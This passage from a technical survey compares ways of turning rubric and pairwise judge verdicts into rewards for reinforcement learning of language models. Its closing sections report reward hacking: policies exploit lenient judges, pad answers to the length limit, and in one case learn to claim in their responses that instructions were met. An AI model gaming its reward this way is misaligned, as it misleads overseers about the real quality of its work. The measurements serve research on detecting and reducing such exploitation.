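*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a project on agents that plan tasks on phones, rejects separate normalisation because it changes the developer's chosen weights and can alter the ranking of attempts. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this change, showing that for each prompt GDPO in effect divides the stated weight $w_k$ of reward $k$ by that reward's standard deviation $\sigma_k$. In the brevity example, the standard deviations are 0.022 for quality and 0.5 for the bonus, so with equal stated weights a point of quality counts 22 times as much as a point of bonus. The effect is small for pass-or-fail rewards in groups of four, because their nonzero standard deviations are all similar.

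*Qwen-Planner-Agent* adds the rewards first, then divides by a shared standard deviation that has a set minimum. The minimum applies when the agent already succeeds at almost every attempt and the remaining differences are mostly in efficiency. It equals the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward at a chosen high success rate (0.3 for a rate of 90%). All the rewards share this denominator, so the weights keep their original meaning.

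Correlated rewards cause another problem. If two criteria almost always pass together, adding their z-scores counts what they share twice. With correlations $\rho_{jk}$ between the rewards, the covariance of the total with the z-score of reward $k$ is

$$w_k + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

Suppose an accuracy reward and a format reward each have unit variance, their correlation is 0.98, and their weights are 1 and 0.3. Their covariances with the weighted total are then 1.29 and 1.28, so the total follows format almost as closely as accuracy.

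Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction that transforms the z-scores to remove their correlations before combining them. This can backfire because, for two rewards with weights $a$ and $b$, it makes the smaller weight negative whenever the rewards' correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment with nearly identical rewards, the policy learned to avoid the correct format, and its format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

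On tool calling, the correction raised the average training reward over GDPO by 3.8% with three rewards and 3.9% with four. But it did not improve accuracy on new problems, which was 0.03 lower with four rewards. Removing near-duplicate criteria from the rubric would be a simpler remedy.

### Rescaling each criterion

Each graded criterion has its own spread of scores, so a rubric can contain many rewards on different scales. For example, a criterion that compares a copied text with the original might give more than 0.9 both to a response with one mistake and to a response with ten. Stretching these scores separates the two responses, but it could also make the best of several bad responses look excellent.

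Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, limit the stretching with a threshold $\tau$. Their method maps the scores $s_i$ on one criterion to a range from $\ell$ to $u$:

$$\tilde s_i = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The lower end $\ell$ is 0 if the lowest score in the group is below the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end $u$ is 1 if the highest score is above the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, three groups would change as follows.

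| Group | Original scores | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91 | 1, 0.79, 0.50 |
| Some pass | 0.90, 0.60, 0.10 | 1, 0.63, 0 |
| All fail | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.25, 0 |

The guard keeps the best response in the failing group from getting full credit, but that response still gets half.

The method then adds the weighted scores, but sets the reward to zero if the response fails any essential criterion (a rescaled score below 0.5) or has rescaled scores of at least 0.5 but below 1 on two or more of them. Combined with the stretching, this rule can be harsh. If every response scores above 0.9 on two essential criteria before rescaling, a response that is second best on both still gets a reward of zero.

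Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Where a criterion allowed it, a language model extracted a value from the response and a program checked that value. For other criteria, a judge gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The extracting model was not given the correct value, so it could not copy it. In an audit with responses designed to fool the scoring, 18.0% of verdicts wrongly gave credit. The rate was 22.4% when the scoring model was given everything, and 21.2% without the checking program.

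The untrained model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. Rewards for the final answer alone raised this to 76.4–77.4, depending on the training data, and the rubric rewards raised it to 77.7–78.2. No experiment removed only the rescaling, so its share of the gain is unknown. Most of the benchmarks have short, checkable answers, so they are a limited guide to performance on essays or advice.

### Dropping criteria that say little

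Another option is to leave out criteria whose scores carry little information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, compute a z-score for each criterion only if it passes three tests:

- It has a reliability rating of at least 0.8.
- At least six of the eight responses have a valid score.
- The standard deviation exceeds 5% of the criterion's possible range.

A criterion that fails any of these tests contributes zero for that group. The method also limits z-scores to between −5 and 5, but this has no effect in a group of eight, where no z-score can exceed 2.65. The reliability test had little effect in the experiments because Huang and colleagues set the rating of every criterion to 1, so in practice the filter removed criteria with missing or nearly constant scores.

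A fixed cutoff can discard real differences along with noise. The quality scores in the brevity example have a standard deviation of 0.022, below the cutoff of 0.05. If quality and brevity were two criteria in this system, it would drop quality and rank the responses by the brevity bonus alone.

The full method also groups criteria by the ability they test, such as explaining causes or assessing evidence. For each question, it finds the policy's weakest ability, adds hints about that ability when generating some of the responses, and gives extra credit for improving it. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science questions and compared this method with two others that used rubrics.

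| Training | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA-Diamond | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 81.4 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| Criteria added, then normalised, with hints during generation | 69.3 | 81.2 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| Criteria normalised, then averaged | 69.4 | 84.0 | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| Full method | 71.9 | 85.8 | 47.6 | 55.0 |

Normalising each criterion before adding did at least as well as adding first on all four tests. The second and third rows also use different hints, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order. The results still suggest that most of the full method's gain on RubricHub, the benchmark closest to the training data, came from ordinary rubric rewards.

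### Adding criteria to pairwise rewards

Win rates partly avoid the problem of different scales, because they always lie between 0 and 1 and average one half within a group. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate win rate for each criterion. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair among eight responses on one criterion at a time, such as whether a story's plot is coherent.

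Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With three criteria, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Motwani and colleagues chose the interval after training on single criteria and finding that overall story quality peaked at about step 100, then declined even as the policy kept improving on the criterion.

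Win rates also give unreliable criteria less influence. If the judge ranks eight responses consistently, their win rates run evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. If it picks winners at random, the standard deviation is typically about 0.19. Converting each criterion's win rates to z-scores would remove this difference. The method leaves them as they are and uses Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

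The next table separates the effect of comparing responses from the effect of adding criteria gradually. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the win rates are for its short stories against those of the untrained model.

| Training | Win rate on stories | Improvement on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added gradually, separate scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
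| Criteria added gradually, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement on stories came from comparisons, while most of the improvement on health came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so separate scores already work well. The 13 health criteria came from HealthBench's rubrics, which gives the method some advantage on that test, but the method also slightly outperformed training with a specific rubric for each prompt (13.5%).

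Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. It is less certain exactly how much the gradual schedule contributed, because three runs that introduced the criteria in random orders had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%. This 7.1-point range is wider than the 4.3-point difference between the full method and comparisons with a fixed rubric.

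The paper also tests two bonuses of the kind in the brevity example. One rewards a story whose internal representation in the model differs from those of the other stories. The other rewards a story that, when placed in the prompt as an example, makes the other stories easier for the model to predict. The reward adds the z-scores of these bonuses to the weighted win rate:

$$r_i = r_{\text{pairwise},i} + 0.1\,z_{\text{variety},i} + 0.1\,z_{\text{usefulness},i}$$

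The win rate on stories fell from 73.9% to 60.0% with the variety bonus alone and to 66.0% with both bonuses. On a separate writing benchmark by Lech Mazur, the score rose from 80.9 to 82.2 with the variety bonus alone and to 82.3 with both.

A weight of 0.1 has a larger effect here than in the brevity example, because the pairwise reward is a win rate, not a z-score. Winning one more comparison raises a response's win rate by 1/7, or about 0.14, which is as much as the response would gain from a lead of 1.43 standard deviations on one bonus. Motwani and colleagues tried only weights of 0 and 0.1, and a weight between them might have kept more of the original gain.

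### From comparisons to bounded bonuses

Behavioral Self-Rewarding, which Wu and colleagues designed for coding agents, brings together comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit and z-scores. Unit tests give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the method adds small bonuses and penalties among attempts with the same result:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and the tests divide them into passing and failing attempts.
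2. Software shortens the record of each attempt by removing the agent's private reasoning and condensing long outputs.
3. The current policy acts as the judge and compares attempts with the same result. Among failing attempts, it looks for progress towards the real bug. It also sees the correct solution, which the policy cannot see while working on the task.
4. With up to four attempts, the judge compares every pair. With more, it holds several rounds in which attempts with similar records meet, as in a Swiss chess tournament. Eight attempts take five rounds of four comparisons, or 20 instead of 28.
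5. A regularised Bradley–Terry fit gives each attempt a strength. The judge marks each preference as slight, clear or strong, and these count once, twice or three times in the fit.
6. The method converts the strengths to z-scores and sets those between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. This range is the *deadzone*.
7. It compresses the remaining scores, subtracts their mean and divides them by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1.
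8. It multiplies the results by a small number, 0.15 for failing attempts, and adds them to the test rewards.

The deadzone and the compression use one formula:

$$u_i = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh\left(\frac{\max(|z_i| - 0.5,\ 0)}{0.5}\right)$$

The next table shows these steps for four failing attempts. The z-scores are slightly smaller than in earlier examples because the method divides by $n-1$ to compute the variance.

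| Fitted strength | z-score | After the deadzone and compression | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 0.150 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.56 | −0.12 | −0.034 |
| −0.9 | −0.84 | −0.60 | −0.116 |

Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the largest adjustments for failing and passing attempts, so that failing attempts get at most $a_0$ and passing attempts get at least $1 - a_1$. Wu and colleagues require $a_0 + a_1 < 1$, so every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one. In their main experiments, they used $a_0 = 0.15$ and $a_1 = 0$, so they adjusted only the failing attempts.

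The deadzone removes small differences near the middle of a group, but it does not detect groups whose differences are all noise. Unless all the strengths are equal, at least one z-score falls outside the deadzone, and the final division scales the largest remaining score to the full 0.15. The training algorithm limits this effect because, like RLOO, it does not divide by the standard deviation, so a group in which every attempt fails produces only a small update.

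### Did the bonuses help?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The table shows the average share solved and the standard deviation over three evaluation runs.

| Model and training length | Test rewards only | With bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% ± 0.5 | 33.2% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% ± 1.1 | 34.7% ± 1.0 |
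| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% ± 1.7 | 35.5% ± 0.8 |

The smaller model's gain of 2.6 points at 400 steps is more than twice the spread between evaluation runs, but the larger model's gain of 1.1 points is within that spread. The spread comes from retesting the same trained model, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. The averages also rose on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench-Live, one of the two, the increase for the smaller model at 400 steps was from 6.3% to 8.1%.

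The clearest sign that the ranking mattered comes from a control with random bonuses of the same size. At 270 steps, the smaller model solved 30.9% of problems with random bonuses, about the same as with test rewards alone. It solved 45.0% of problems at least once in three tries with test rewards alone, 42.8% with random bonuses, and 46.6% with the judge's bonuses.

Other variations had smaller effects, and their differences from the full method's 33.2% are no larger than the spread between its evaluation runs. Adjusting only the passing attempts gave 32.0%, and adjusting both passing and failing attempts gave 33.1%, so the extra comparisons among passing attempts brought no benefit. The model solved 32.0% without the deadzone and compression, and 32.6% with the deadzone alone.

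The comparisons added about 20% to training time. Even so, the smaller model did better after 270 steps with bonuses than after 400 steps without them. The judge's verdicts agreed moderately with those of a stronger model, Kimi K2.5. The macro-F1 was about 0.6 to 0.7 and declined somewhat late in training.

Wu and colleagues saw no clear improvement in early trials with rubric scores or with a single ranking of the whole group, but they did not tune either alternative. They also did not try replacing the Bradley–Terry strengths with plain win rates, so the experiments support using the judge's ranking but do not show that the Bradley–Terry fit was necessary.

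## Do comparisons train better models than pointwise scores?

When the same judge provides both kinds of reward, comparisons usually train better models for chat, writing and research reports than pointwise rubric scores do. In several experiments, however, the judge that provided the rewards also graded the results. Comparisons also require much more judging than pointwise scores. The best evidence for pointwise scores comes from tasks with explicit instructions, where a program can check some of the criteria.

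### The arguments for each format

A judge that scores replies separately has to apply the same standard each time. If one reply to the patient gets a 7 and the next gets an 8, the second may be better, or the judge may just have scored it more leniently. A judge that sees both replies only has to choose between them, and it can notice that one names black stools while the other mentions only "changes in your stools". Choosing between replies doesn't require a fixed scale, and neither does GRPO.

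However, a judge that sees two responses side by side may still be unable to tell which is better. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) asked language models to judge attempts at landing a simulated spacecraft, using separate scores, rankings and direct comparisons. When two attempts had nearly equal true rewards, the models' judgments were close to chance in all three formats.

The main practical argument for pointwise scores is that the amount of grading only doubles when the group doubles in size. A developer can also trace each point to a criterion. Xie and colleagues add that pairwise verdicts can be derived from rubric scores, but not the other way around. With the patient's rubric, a reply that omits only black stools scores 0.759 and one that omits only the advice to stop taking ibuprofen scores 0.655, so the first wins. A developer who knew only that the first reply won could not tell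 which criterion the second one failed, or whether either reply was safe, because the best of several dangerous replies still wins all its comparisons.

Preference data can also train a pointwise judge. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one on pairs of responses with a known preference, then uses the judge's score for each response as the reward in GRPO.

Studies of learned reward models have found mixed results on which format works better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites experiments in which training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech recordings by quality. In the early Atari experiments, neither format consistently led to higher game scores.

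### Research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* compares several kinds of reward on a task where the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches the web and writes a long report. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each training question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used it to judge groups of eight reports. The runs had the same data, judge and number of steps, but turned the judgments into rewards in different ways:

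- For a single score, the judge read the whole rubric and rated the report from 0 to 10.
- For a rubric score, the judge rated the report on each criterion separately, and a formula averaged the ratings with weights of 3, 2 and 1.
- For the all-pairs reward, the judge compared every pair of reports using the rubric, and each report's reward was its win rate.
- For the tournament reward, the judge compared reports in random groups of two or four. Winners earned a point and advanced. After one to eight tournaments, the method rescaled the total points to run from 0 for the worst report to 1 for the best.

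The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of research reports.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.1 | – |
| Single score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Single score, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Rubric score, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Rubric score, Dr. GRPO | 37.0 | 37.5 |
| Rubric score, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
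| Tournaments (ten settings) | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 |

After one pass, the all-pairs reward led every pointwise method, but after two, GDPO with rubric scores had caught up with it. The best of ten tournament settings finished 4.4 points ahead of GDPO, but it was selected by its score on the test itself. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only about a point more than GDPO. Running more tournaments did not consistently improve results. With groups of two, three tournaments gave the best result after one pass and the worst after two. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance probably explains some of these changes.

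The training judge also graded these reports, which could have biased the results, so the researchers had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, regrade the policies from the end of the first pass. The all-pairs policy scored 35.5, GDPO 33.5 and the tournament policies 38.6 to 43.1. GRPO with rubric scores, which had the best pointwise result under the training judge, scored 24.2, the lowest of any trained policy, so much of its apparent improvement may have been specific to that judge. The policies trained on comparisons still scored higher than those trained on pointwise scores, but the regrading does not cover the second pass, when GDPO caught up.

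The differences were smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. The untrained policy scored 47.3, the best pointwise policy 50.6, the all-pairs policy 51.7, and the tournament policies between 51.1 and 52.5.

### Chat and writing

In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on shorter tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 general prompts, with eight responses per prompt and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, then averaged the trained model's scores on four chat and writing benchmarks. Six pointwise methods averaged between 52.7 and 56.1, while four earlier comparison methods averaged between 57.8 and 61.8. The gap was wider with an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where pointwise methods averaged between 34.9 and 39.9 and comparison methods between 46.6 and 48.0.

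Their own method compares every pair of responses on each criterion separately. This produces a table of win rates with one row per response and one column per criterion. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the current responses and doesn't duplicate another criterion, and the method combines this weight with the criterion's stated importance. It then computes the reward from two distances:

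$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

$D_i^+$ is the distance from the response's weighted results to an imaginary response that matches the group's best result on every criterion. $D_i^-$ is the distance to one that matches the worst result on every criterion. A response that is best on every criterion gets 1, and one that is worst on every criterion gets 0.

This method averaged 63.0. When Shen and colleagues filled the same table with separate scores instead of win rates, the average fell to 57.9. This is a fairly direct test of the format, because the policy, judge, rubrics and reward formula stayed the same. The formula also mattered, since training with a plain weighted average of the win rates reached only 59.8.

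Training with comparisons instead of scores added 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 1.4 on WildBench and 1.9 on WritingBench. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also compare pairs of responses, so the training resembles the test. The same model also judged responses in both training and testing. The average gain of 5.2 points may therefore overstate how much improvement people would notice.

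Tournaments did worse than a plain pairwise ranking in this experiment (57.8 against 61.5), although they usually do better on research reports. The best way to arrange comparisons may depend on the task.

### Rubrics that guide the comparison

In both of these experiments, the judge used a rubric while comparing responses, so comparisons and rubrics are not really alternatives. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, combine them more closely by writing a new rubric for every pair. The researchers, several of whom also developed Writing-Zero, use an ordinary language model as the judge without training it further:

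1. The judge lists the meaningful differences between two responses.
2. It writes weighted criteria for those differences, following a general guideline called a meta-rubric.
3. It gives each criterion a verdict from −2, if the first response is much worse, to 2, if it is much better.
4. Software averages the verdicts using the weights.
5. Programs add or subtract points for rules they can check, such as a word limit.

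Suppose reply A names black stools and reply B suggests heat for the back pain. If the first criterion has weight 3 and verdict 2, and the second has weight 1 and verdict −1, A's score against B is (3 × 2 − 1)/4 = 1.25. During training, the judge compares each response with one random response from the same group, as in Writing-Zero.

A search process improves the meta-rubric, which contains the general principles of good evaluation. In each round, a language model proposes 32 edited versions, and the four that agree best with about 2,000 human preferences go on to the next round. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well judges pick the better response, the improved version scored 90.7 and the original scored 85.4.

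With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, the full system averaged 89.4 on four such tests, and a pointwise version averaged 86.1. Without the first step, listing the differences, the full system's average fell to 87.5, so that step accounts for more than half of its lead over the pointwise version.

Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards.

| Benchmark | Learned reward model | Pointwise rubric | Pairwise rubric |
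|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The pairwise version led the pointwise one by 1.9 points on average, with more than half of that lead coming from JudgeMark-v2. The gain on IFScale is useful evidence because that benchmark checks explicit instructions, so the gain can't be due to a grader sharing the training judge's preferences. However, the experiment used only one policy, and the pairwise version could tailor its criteria to the differences between two responses, so better criteria may explain part of the gain.

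### Helpfulness training for Beam

Reflection used a simpler combination to make Beam more helpful in conversation. Its judge used the same rubric for every prompt, with nine attributes covering safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding the user's intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. The judge compared each response with a fixed anchor response and chose one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which Reflection mapped to rewards between 0 and 1. The two responses appeared in the same order throughout a prompt's group, so any position bias cancelled out.

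Reflection found that these five verdicts worked better than two alternatives. Pointwise scores filled only about a quarter of the reward range within each group, and preference logits (raw scores for how strongly the judge prefers one response) saturated. Z-score normalisation can stretch a narrow range, but anything subtracted from the reward, such as Beam's length penalty, still has more influence when the range is narrow. The report gives no results for policies trained with the alternatives, so it doesn't show how much the five verdicts helped.

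The anchors determined how difficult the comparisons were. If they were too weak, the policy beat them almost every time from the start. Responses from mid-sized models worked at first but were too weak by the end of training. Anchors that are too strong cause the opposite problem, as in *QUEST*. Reflection generated anchor candidates with several models. For each prompt, it went through the candidates in a fixed order of preference and used the first that passed checks for accuracy and outdated information. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed.

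The first version of this training improved the policy briefly, then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge. The second used a stronger judge and stronger anchors, but progress stopped early. The third added fixes for the ways the policy was exploiting the reward, and the policy improved steadily until the end of training.

Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human judgments on 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair of responses, and the final label was the average of the three judgments that agreed most. Ratings of the different attributes mostly rose and fell together, and their common factor had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. This supports giving each response a single strength, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

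People cared most about coverage in the early, weaker versions of the model, but focus became more important to them as the model improved. A reward with fixed weights would still have favored coverage after this change, so Reflection recalibrated its judges regularly.

To measure progress, Reflection had a separate judge, also calibrated on human preferences, compare models with six reference models on 455 prompts. A Bradley–Terry fit to the results predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. Human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. Even 300 human comparisons would have a sampling error of about 3 points, so such a close match is partly luck. The match is still good evidence that Beam's gains weren't limited to comparisons made by a judge. Not all of the gain came from training with comparisons, because better supervised training had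 already raised the starting model's predicted win rate from about 24% to 37%.

### What the extra judging costs

Comparisons can make training several times slower. In *Tournament-GRPO*, the first pass took 11.5 hours on average with pointwise rewards, 67.8 hours with three tournaments per group and 88.6 hours with every pair compared. Training time doesn't closely track the number of judgments. The run with one tournament per group took 59.7 hours, although a tournament takes seven judgments and scoring eight reports individually takes eight.

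*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. In both formats, policies trained with judges that reasoned before answering scored well under a stronger judge, while policies trained with judges that did not reason learned to exploit those judges.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the judge processed 2.00 billion tokens for their full pairwise method and 0.07 billion for the best pointwise baseline. Judging all criteria in one call cut the pairwise total to 0.52 billion and lowered the average score only from 63.0 to 62.2. That total was still about seven times the baseline's.

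A fairer test would give the pointwise judge the same budget, perhaps by scoring each response several times and averaging the scores. Liu and Wang (2026) found in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that their pointwise judge identified the better of two responses 68.1% of the time with one judgment per response and 73.5% with five. They did not test whether the repeated judgments also trained a better policy.

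Pointwise judging can also be made much faster. Xie and colleagues trained their probes, simple classifiers that read a judge's internal activations, on 500 responses that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43. Judging took a total of 2.3 hours with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, compared with 25.0 hours for an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts. The length of the whole training run fell by less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because many judgments ran in parallel.

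A larger probe was not always better. The next table shows each probe's agreement with GPT-4o alongside the rubric score of the policy it trained.

| Size of the judge model (parameters) | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The two largest probes agreed best with GPT-4o but trained worse policies than the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. The larger probes' scores were more often close to the extremes, so the scores of different responses may have differed too little for GRPO to learn from.

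When its scores were used to choose between two responses, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe agreed with GPT-4o, which had supplied its training labels, on 88.8% of science pairs. Rubric-RM, the pairwise judge from *OpenRubrics*, agreed with GPT-4o on at most 67.0%, even when the researchers excluded outputs they could not read.

GPT-4o also graded the final policies, but a small blind comparison by members of the research team supports the result. They preferred the trained policy's answer to the untrained policy's in 72 of 100 cases. These training runs show that pointwise rewards can be useful and inexpensive to compute, but none of the runs used comparisons as the reward, so they don't show that pointwise rewards work better than comparisons.

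### Which tasks favour which format?

The strongest results for pointwise rubrics come from instruction following. In Liu and Wang's ReVeR, one 4-billion-parameter model writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and another judges each response separately. The rubric contains hard rules, which a response passes or fails, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The reward is the number of hard rules passed plus a fraction below 1 for the principles, so the principles affect the ranking only between responses that pass the same number of rules. To check rules such as word limits, the judge can write and run a short program.

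The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either ReVeR or one of two 8-billion-parameter pairwise rubric judges. ReVeR has two versions because Liu and Wang also tried to improve its rubric writer with reinforcement learning. IFEval and MulDimIF test instruction following, and Arena-Hard compares chat responses.

| Reward | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
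|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-RM, pairwise | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, pairwise | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR, pointwise | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR with the improved rubric writer, pointwise | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

The pointwise rewards did best on instruction following, while Rubric-ARM did best on chat. However, training with Rubric-ARM made the policy worse at following instructions than before, and most of its gain on chat disappeared after the adjustment for style. The policy had learned to generate claims that its responses met the instructions.

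Comparisons are most useful when quality is hard to divide into separate checks, as with the short stories in the experiments by Motwani and colleagues.

The results of Liu and Wang don't isolate the effect of the format, because the judges also differed in size, training and access to tools. In one example, the user asked for a response containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other had 13. Both ReVeR and Rubric-ARM included this rule in their rubrics. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program, which a pairwise judge could also do, and picked the right response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM's judge only read the responses and picked the wrong one in all six.

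## How do models exploit these rewards, and what reduces it?

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in evaluation, because the policy learns to produce the responses that the judge wrongly rewards. The training reward cannot reveal this reward hacking, since it rises whether or not the responses improve. Researchers therefore also score the same responses with a stronger judge that is not used in training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

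In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as a policy kept optimising a learned reward model, a better measure of quality rose, peaked and then declined. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *Rubric Dropout* and report the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its responses to the hardest HealthBench conversations. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps, and late in that run every response reached the length limit.

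A growing gap between the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's is better evidence of exploitation than a large one. A training judge that is merely lenient produces a constant gap, so leniency can't explain a gap that grows or one score falling while the other rises. The test isn't conclusive, because the stronger judge may have its own biases that matter more as the policy's style changes.

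### When the judge gives credit too easily

A growing gap can come from a judge that marks unmet criteria as met. Even with a perfect judge, the policy can exploit a rubric that leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the responses with the same rubrics.

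Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. To see what happened during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new passes that all three panel members reject, weighted by the criteria's importance:

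$$E = \frac{\text{weight of new passes that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new passes}}$$

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent new successes were false. False successes rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Quality also suffered on HealthBench, where the score with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

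The trend in the exploitation rate is more reliable than its level. A judge that sometimes changes its verdict at random will create new passes, and many of these will be errors even if the policy has learned nothing. Also, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did on a separate set of responses, so some of the measured exploitation under that judge may be ordinary disagreement between similarly good judges.

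The 53,447 false passes fell into three groups. In 36%, the judge passed a compound criterion when the response met only part of it. For example, a response might tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen but not to speak to a doctor. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as "changes in your stools" for black stools. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same for both judges. Splitting compound criteria might prevent many of these errors with either judge, though the study did not test this.

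### When the rubric leaves things out

Better judging solved only part of the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

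| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for judging without the rubric favored conciseness. They listed it as a quality to rate and required a long list with several errors to score lower than a short, accurate answer. Doctors might weigh completeness differently. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which used criteria that physicians had agreed on, also found that rubric training made medical answers longer and less appropriate.

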